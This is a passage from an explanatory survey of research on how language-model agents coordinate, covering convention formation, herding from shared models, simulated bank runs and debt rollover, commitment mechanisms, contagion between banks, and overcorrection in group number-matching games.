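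The researchers also had models write programs that could play either role. The table gives average scores, with three pairs of programs for each figure in the middle column:

| | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
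| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 wrote compatible programs nearly every time when paired with another run of the same model, but separate runs of Claude or of DeepSeek often settled on opposite conventions. Many programs put the animals in alphabetical order, with cat before dog, but disagreed about whether "on" or "off" came first. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

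### More reasoning, and principles agreed in advance

Extra reasoning had mixed effects on play in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that when smaller models reasoned for longer, they were more likely to convince themselves that a shared convention existed. They reported the same for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores varied too much between games to show a clear trend. Newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74%, Grok 4.5's from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 6% to 11%.

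These failures differ from those of agents that reason to different depths. Alice needs to notice that Bob's reading of the light is uncertain, not to reason more steps ahead than he does. More thinking helps only if it leads her to notice this.

Hayler and colleagues got much better results by giving every agent the same short set of written principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their first version instructs an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by considering whether a different but equivalent convention would work just as well. With these principles in the prompt, all 16 pairings of four models scored 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Worked examples from other games helped far less.

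This result doesn't show that the principles have to be shared. Once Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal, so it makes no difference whether he has read the same text. Sharing should matter more when both agents must choose a convention and each needs to expect the other to choose the same one.

The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice can reveal the answer in an early round so that Bob learns what her signal means. They can then use the signal without losing points. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both scored exactly 50 because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. An AI system also searched for better wording by trial and error, and produced a single sentence favouring actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might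 have. This sentence did better than the handwritten principles in tests with Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Conventions that grow out of repeated meetings

Agents that interact often enough can create a convention without relying on any principles. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with groups of 24 copies of one model in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

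All four models tested reached a group-wide convention, three of them by about the 15th round. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between two letters, it kept its letter 99% of the time after a first match and switched 97% of the time after a first mismatch. A simple program with that rule would also tend towards agreement, so the agents didn't need beliefs about beliefs to reach a convention.

Testing one agent alone didn't reveal which convention a group would choose. Llama 3.1 agents were about equally likely to choose the letter Q or M in their first two interactions, but by the third they chose M 56% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. Later interactions reinforced this small preference until groups favoured M.

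Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In earlier experiments with people, it took about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming game is well known, so the models might be reproducing published results. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that agents have to adapt to the choices they encounter. This is a good point, since an agent can't learn from published results which letter its particular group will settle on. But remembering that groups converge could still encourage an agent to copy its partners.

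A later test found that part of the speed can come from a shared cue, such as the order in which agents see the names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models, ten of which usually formed conventions when every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start. Small changes to the prompt could matter more than shuffling. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when its persona appeared as a sentence, and in none when the same persona appeared as a table.

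Each of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, which may have made agreement easier. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of models and pairs of people both developed conventions, while pairs of one model and one person consistently failed to. One possible reason is that the models shared biases in how they interpreted messages.

### Whether shared models make markets move together

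In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could promote herding in financial markets because many firms would get the same signal from one underlying model or data supplier. The earlier discussion of the bank-run experiments covered shared data, and the results here are relevant to his concern about shared models.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested what happens to a better model's advantage as more agents use it. In their minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose agents built on a weaker model lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and agents built on a stronger model detect this and choose the other side with probability q. The strong agents win as long as they are few. If they all keep following the same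 rule, their side becomes the crowded one once their share of the population passes

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

When ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, this happens at a share of 25%. Above that share, spotting the lean more reliably only makes an agent more likely to join the losing crowd.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small advantage over agents built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number to help it vary its choice didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number. The pilot tested only one pair of models, and the evidence that the Pro agents detected which way the crowd was leaning is weak. A shared rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so shared habits alone could cause the problem.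 *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly reports that language models competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than simple baselines.

Copies of one model give similar answers to the same prompt, and they remain too similar when they would gain by differing. In an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, using different models cut agreement from 27% to 8%. This benefit may shrink as models improve. Chong and colleagues cite work by Ross and others in which the actions of different language models became more correlated as the models became more capable.

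Agents that share a model don't always act alike, though. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, investor agents with the same model and prompt still split between redeeming and staying when the decision was close. Real firms also write their own prompts, buy different data and serve different clients. Ballestero and colleagues tried one kind of variety by giving copies the personas of people from their human sample, without varying the copies' information or goals. The copies became somewhat more like people but still made the same choice too often when they were trying to differ.

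The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. Ballestero and colleagues cite a bargaining study that found no sign that deals made through AI were more alike than deals between people, and another study that found AI was making cryptocurrency traders behave more alike.

Agreeing often is also different from changing behavior together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies independently has a 60% chance of selling after a piece of news. Any two of them agree only 52% of the time, yet about 600 sell every time, and traders could learn to expect that. The dangerous case is news that raises every copy's chance of selling from 10% to 90% at once. Experiments in which agents name a city or a letter can't measure such a shift. A better test would give the same news to agents whose owners had written their own prompts and supplied their own data, and compare how much the share of sellers changed when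 the owners all used one model and when they used several.

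## Panics over repeated rounds and how commitments stop them

Depositors and speculators can usually wait, see what the others did, and choose again. Their observations affect their beliefs about the fundamental and about each other. A currency peg looks stronger after surviving an attack, but a bank that survives a wave of withdrawals has less money left to meet the next one.

### What a failed attack reveals

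In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let agents attack the regime from the earlier global game in every period until it falls. The regime's strength θ never changes, and only attacks made in the same period add up. Each agent gets a new private signal of θ every period and combines it with its earlier ones. Agents see that the regime is still standing, but not how many others attacked.

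The first period works like the static global game, so regimes below a single threshold fall. If the regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that its strength is above that threshold. The chain of reasoning in the static game starts from the possibility that the regime would fall even if nobody attacked. A failed attack rules that out, so from then on there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

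A second attack becomes possible only if agents learn more. Suppose attacking costs 0.4, agents initially believe that θ is around 1 (with a standard deviation of 0.5), and each new signal has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the equations of Angeletos and colleagues, regimes weaker than about 0.43 fall in the first period. If the regime survives, no attack can happen in periods 2 to 9, because an agent with low signals knows that θ is above 0.43 and its signals are still too imprecise to convince it that θ is only slightly above. By the tenth period, its combined signals are accurate enough. If agents with low signals now expect each other to attack, they will attack, and any regime weaker than about 0.55 will fall.

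They may also expect each other to hold back, and then no attack occurs. The game therefore has multiple equilibria again, even though the signals in each period would leave only one in a static game. In this example, regimes stronger than 0.6 survive in every equilibrium but may face any number of attacks. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that fundamentals can predict whether a regime will fall but not when attacks will come. Periods of calm and danger can alternate without any change in the regime itself, and the calm lasts longer when new information arrives slowly.

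A second attack is possible here because agents initially expected the regime to be strong, which kept the first attack small. With the flat prior used earlier, the first attack brings down every regime with strength below 0.6, so no further attack can follow.

Public news makes the timing even less predictable, since a bad enough report can make an attack possible in any period. If agents also get some indication of how many joined a failed attack, another attack may become possible immediately. A central bank can prevent an attack by making it more expensive, for example by raising interest rates. But the bank may need larger increases as speculators learn more, so it may only delay the crisis.

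### Why surviving withdrawals doesn't calm depositors

Angeletos and colleagues deliberately leave out liquidity. A regime that survives an attack by 40% of agents today could survive the same attack tomorrow, but a bank has to pay every depositor who withdraws, which leaves it with less cash for the next run. FRAIL, a set of simulated crises in which Fu and colleagues tested seven language models in September 2026, shows this difference. Its bank has the proportions that *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* derived from Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet.

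Fifteen depositors hold 15 units in total. A depositor can withdraw at face value in any of 12 rounds, or stay to the end and receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank has only 1.125 units of cash. Once that is gone, each further unit withdrawn forces it to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33 at maturity. The withdrawal also cancels a debt of 1.114, so the bank loses about 0.22 per unit. It becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass 8.48 units.

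A bank that has paid out 6 units can therefore pay only about another 2.5. Past withdrawals are bad news about the bank and suggest that other depositors are nervous. Depositors who still have money in the bank when it fails get at most about 0.84 per unit, so staying to the end is better than leaving now only if the bank is at least 59% likely to survive.

### How often language models caused a run

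In each round, every depositor saw the bank's cash and assets at the end of the previous round and the share of deposits withdrawn. Each depositor then reported a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to randomly decide whether it withdrew. Without any way to communicate or make commitments, depositors brought down the bank in 27 of 35 episodes (77%).

Fu and colleagues also tested debt rollover. Eight creditors, whose loans come due at different times over seven rounds, choose whether to renew or demand repayment. The borrower failed in 83% of episodes. In a third game, 15 backers had to pledge 14 units to launch a project, and 23% of projects failed to launch. Waiting does less damage in this game because backers get their pledges back if the project fails.

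The bank failed in every episode with four of the seven models. With DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the bank survived in all five episodes but the borrower failed in all five, so a model that is safe in one kind of crisis may not be safe in another. One model played every role in an episode, so the agents tended to behave similarly. A market with several models might behave differently from any of these single-model groups.

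The failure rates also depend on how fragile the researchers made each institution. They deliberately set the parameters near the tipping point, where success is possible but uncertain. In the debt game, the borrower becomes insolvent if it makes any two repayments before its first assets mature in round 4, so it is not surprising that 26 of the 29 failures came before then. But even with higher asset returns and more cash, four of the models lost the bank in 17 of 20 episodes.

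Some of these failures may not have required panic. If every depositor reported a 7% chance of withdrawing in each round, which looks like a decision to stay, the bank would still lose about 58% of its deposits over 12 rounds on average, enough to bring it down. The depositors couldn't have calculated how these small chances would add up because they didn't know how many rounds there would be. Such a collapse would be a failure of control rather than a result of pessimism about others. But average withdrawal probabilities rose towards 53%, so many runs did turn into a rush.

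The rush is also weak evidence about higher-order beliefs. The prompt included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might indicate higher risk, so a depositor could follow this hint without considering what the others believed. Fu and colleagues collected short explanations but did not ask depositors what they expected the others to do.

### Three ways to make a commitment

Fu and colleagues then gave agents three ways to commit to staying, each in separate episodes:

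- **Paid commitments:** the bank offers depositors extra money to promise not to leave. The promise is binding, and the bank pays only if it survives.
- **Central agreements:** the bank asks depositors to commit without payment. They can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** depositors form a group whose members can't withdraw. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member who leaves can't rejoin.

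The borrower's creditors and the project's backers had similar options. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in failure:

| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Central agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

No method was best in every setting. Fu and colleagues rank the methods by total payoffs, and paid commitments never come first. In crowdfunding, paid commitments had the fewest failures, but projects launched later, in round 3.3 on average compared with round 1.3 for coalitions. In a bank run, promised payments add to the bank's debts and bring it closer to insolvency, so the bank used them sparingly. Paid commitments covered 8.9 units of deposits on average, compared with 11.9 for coalitions.

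### Why early commitments change what others expect

The bank fails only if more than 8.48 of the 15 units leave. If at least 6.52 units are locked in, the bank can't fail, and a depositor who knows this should stay whatever it expects the others to do. Smaller commitments also help: with 5.6 units locked in, about 90% of the remaining deposits would have to leave for the bank to fail, compared with 57% when none are locked in. A commitment therefore reduces strategic uncertainty even if it gives depositors no new information about the bank's assets.

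Timing matters because the amount that has to stay doesn't shrink as depositors leave. That amount, 6.52 units, is 43% of deposits at the start but 59% of what remains after 4 units have left. In the experiment, coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round, nearly enough to make the bank safe.

A hidden commitment keeps its members' money in the bank but can't reassure other depositors. Outsiders learned a coalition's total only if its members voted to announce it. Depositors who had not joined kept their average withdrawal probability near 20%, compared with the 53% that depositors approached without commitments. Under a central agreement, one Claude Sonnet 5 depositor cited a certified commitment of 5.604 units and the absence of withdrawals as reasons to put its own withdrawal probability at 5%.

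That explanation is direct evidence that a visible commitment can affect an agent's decision. The averages are harder to interpret because uncommitted depositors also saw a healthier bank, and may have responded to its balance sheet rather than to what they expected other depositors to do. A cleaner test would show depositors the same balance sheet and vary only whether they learned about the coalition.

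Across all the games, 82% of episodes succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. But a model that readily commits may also be less inclined to withdraw, so some of this difference could come from differences between models. Comparisons of individual models are even less certain because there were only five episodes in each condition. For example, with coalitions, GPT-5.6 Terra lost the bank in all five episodes under the main settings but saved it in three of five under harsher ones.

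### How worry spreads from one bank to another

Depositors in FRAIL saw only totals, while those in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (February 2026) also read posts from other depositors. The study simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, and GPT-4.1 mini played 50 depositors at each. In each round, a depositor saw its bank's probability of default, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and its neighbours' latest posts. Withdrawals raised the probability of default that everyone saw in the next round.

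In one full simulation, Silicon Valley Bank failed first and First Republic followed, while the regional bank survived. The researchers had scripted part of the first two banks' stress to match the events of 2023, so the order of failure is weak evidence for the model. Comparing the channels of contagion is more informative. First Republic failed in 20% of runs when worry could spread only through links between the two banks' depositors, and in 5% when it could spread only through the network of depositors within each bank. With both channels, it failed in 65% of runs, and when news about one bank could also directly raise concern about another, it failed in 85%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but 65% is too large to be the sum of the two separate effects, which is 25%.

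The researchers checked GPT-4.1 mini against a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the people, the language model moved towards the safer bank as the risk increased and withdrew early mainly when the risk was high, but its choices varied less. The check covered only first-round decisions, before anyone could react to a withdrawal, so it gives little support to the part of the model that matters most for contagion.

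The prompt also included the rule that a depositor was more likely to withdraw if its neighbours were worried or many people had just withdrawn. The simulation therefore shows how worry would spread among agents that follow this rule, but not whether language models would behave this way without being told to. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced the same overall pattern, so the cascades don't require beliefs about beliefs.

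The study also reports that its agents came closer to the real withdrawals than global-game theory did, but it wrongly says the theory predicts that over 99% of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would leave. Under the study's rule, depositors withdraw if their signal is below about 0.25. The study puts the bank's strength at 0.93, so the rule predicts almost no withdrawals.

### Correcting too much after feedback

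Groups can also fail to coordinate when nobody has a reason to leave or defect. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), groups of 2 to 17 players had 15 rounds to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Players couldn't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learned either exactly how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low.

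If the total is 10 too low, each player has to predict how much the others will add. If each player in a group of three tries to fix the whole error alone, the total rises by 30. On average, people raised the total by about 7.7 for every 10 it was short, while groups of language models raised it by about 13.9. The models therefore tended to overshoot and then had to correct in the other direction.

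The players overcorrect because they know the size of the error but misjudge how much of it each of them should fix. This differs from overreaction in Morris and Shin's sense. The feedback contains no noise, so players can't give it more weight than its accuracy warrants, and nobody gains by matching the others' numbers.

Knowing the exact error helped people much more than it helped models. In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds when they knew the exact error and 9.3 when they knew only its direction. DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning before it answered, needed 5.0 and 6.7, so it needed fewer rounds than people when given only the direction. People also got faster over successive games, while the models mostly didn't. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

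Much of the evidence suggests that the models corrected too much out of a habit of changing their answers. They changed their numbers in most rounds, even when the group was close to the target. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game in which they knew the exact errors, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no model ever did this. Advising the models to adopt a consistent role and adapt to the group made no systematic difference. A model could also correct too much because it mistakenly expects too little from the other players, and some of the models' written reasoning did consider what others might do.

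Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 14B, a 2024 model, by rewarding it for keeping its number and explaining why this could help the group. During training, the chance that it kept its number rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups often did best between these extremes, when some players changed their numbers and others kept theirs. Because the training rewarded keeping a number rather than accurately predicting the other players, this result suggests that poor control was part of the problem.

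Misreading the rules may also have contributed. During training, a second model graded the responses, with instructions to give no reward to a player that confused its own number with the group's total. The researchers evidently expected this mistake, but they don't report how often it happened.

### When the simulator reverses an agent's choice

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some public reports don't reflect what agents chose. Each group of agents ran on one of seven models and played a stag hunt over one to four rounds. An agent that chose Stag got 4 points if enough others did too and nothing otherwise, while Hare always gave 2. Agents chose in turn and saw the public reports for those who had gone before them. For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed every choice, both in the public report and in the action it carried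 out.

In the main version, the group succeeded if at least three of its five agents chose Stag. When the simulator reversed four agents' choices, the group succeeded in only 12% of rounds. It would have succeeded in 78% if the simulator had carried out the original choices, so the reversals directly caused most of the collapse. Even if all five agents trusted each other and chose Stag, reversing four of their choices left only one agent hunting stag.

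The agents whose choices the simulator didn't alter became somewhat more cautious, and they were more likely to choose Stag when more of the earlier reports were of Stag. A simple rule that estimates the chance of success from those reports and picks the better action matched 83% of their choices. This is consistent with the agents forming beliefs about what others will do, but the experiment didn't measure beliefs, and an agent that copied the majority would often make the same choices.

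Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, matched the rule only about 62% of the time, and its choices showed no clear switch at the point where Stag became worthwhile. Liu and colleagues note that models may have differed in how well they played the game to begin with, so Llama's results are better evidence of a poor grasp of the game than of distrust.

Despite the study's title, trusting the reports was sensible. The simulator reversed the action along with the report, so the report correctly stated what the agent did. When most reports were of Hare, the best reply was usually Hare. In the study's payoff comparison, when the simulator reversed 80% of the group's choices, agents with unaltered choices averaged only 1.44 points per turn, but would have earned 2 by always choosing Hare. They lost points because they kept cooperating after the reports had given them reason to stop. Testing how false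 messages affect beliefs would require altering the reports but not the actions.
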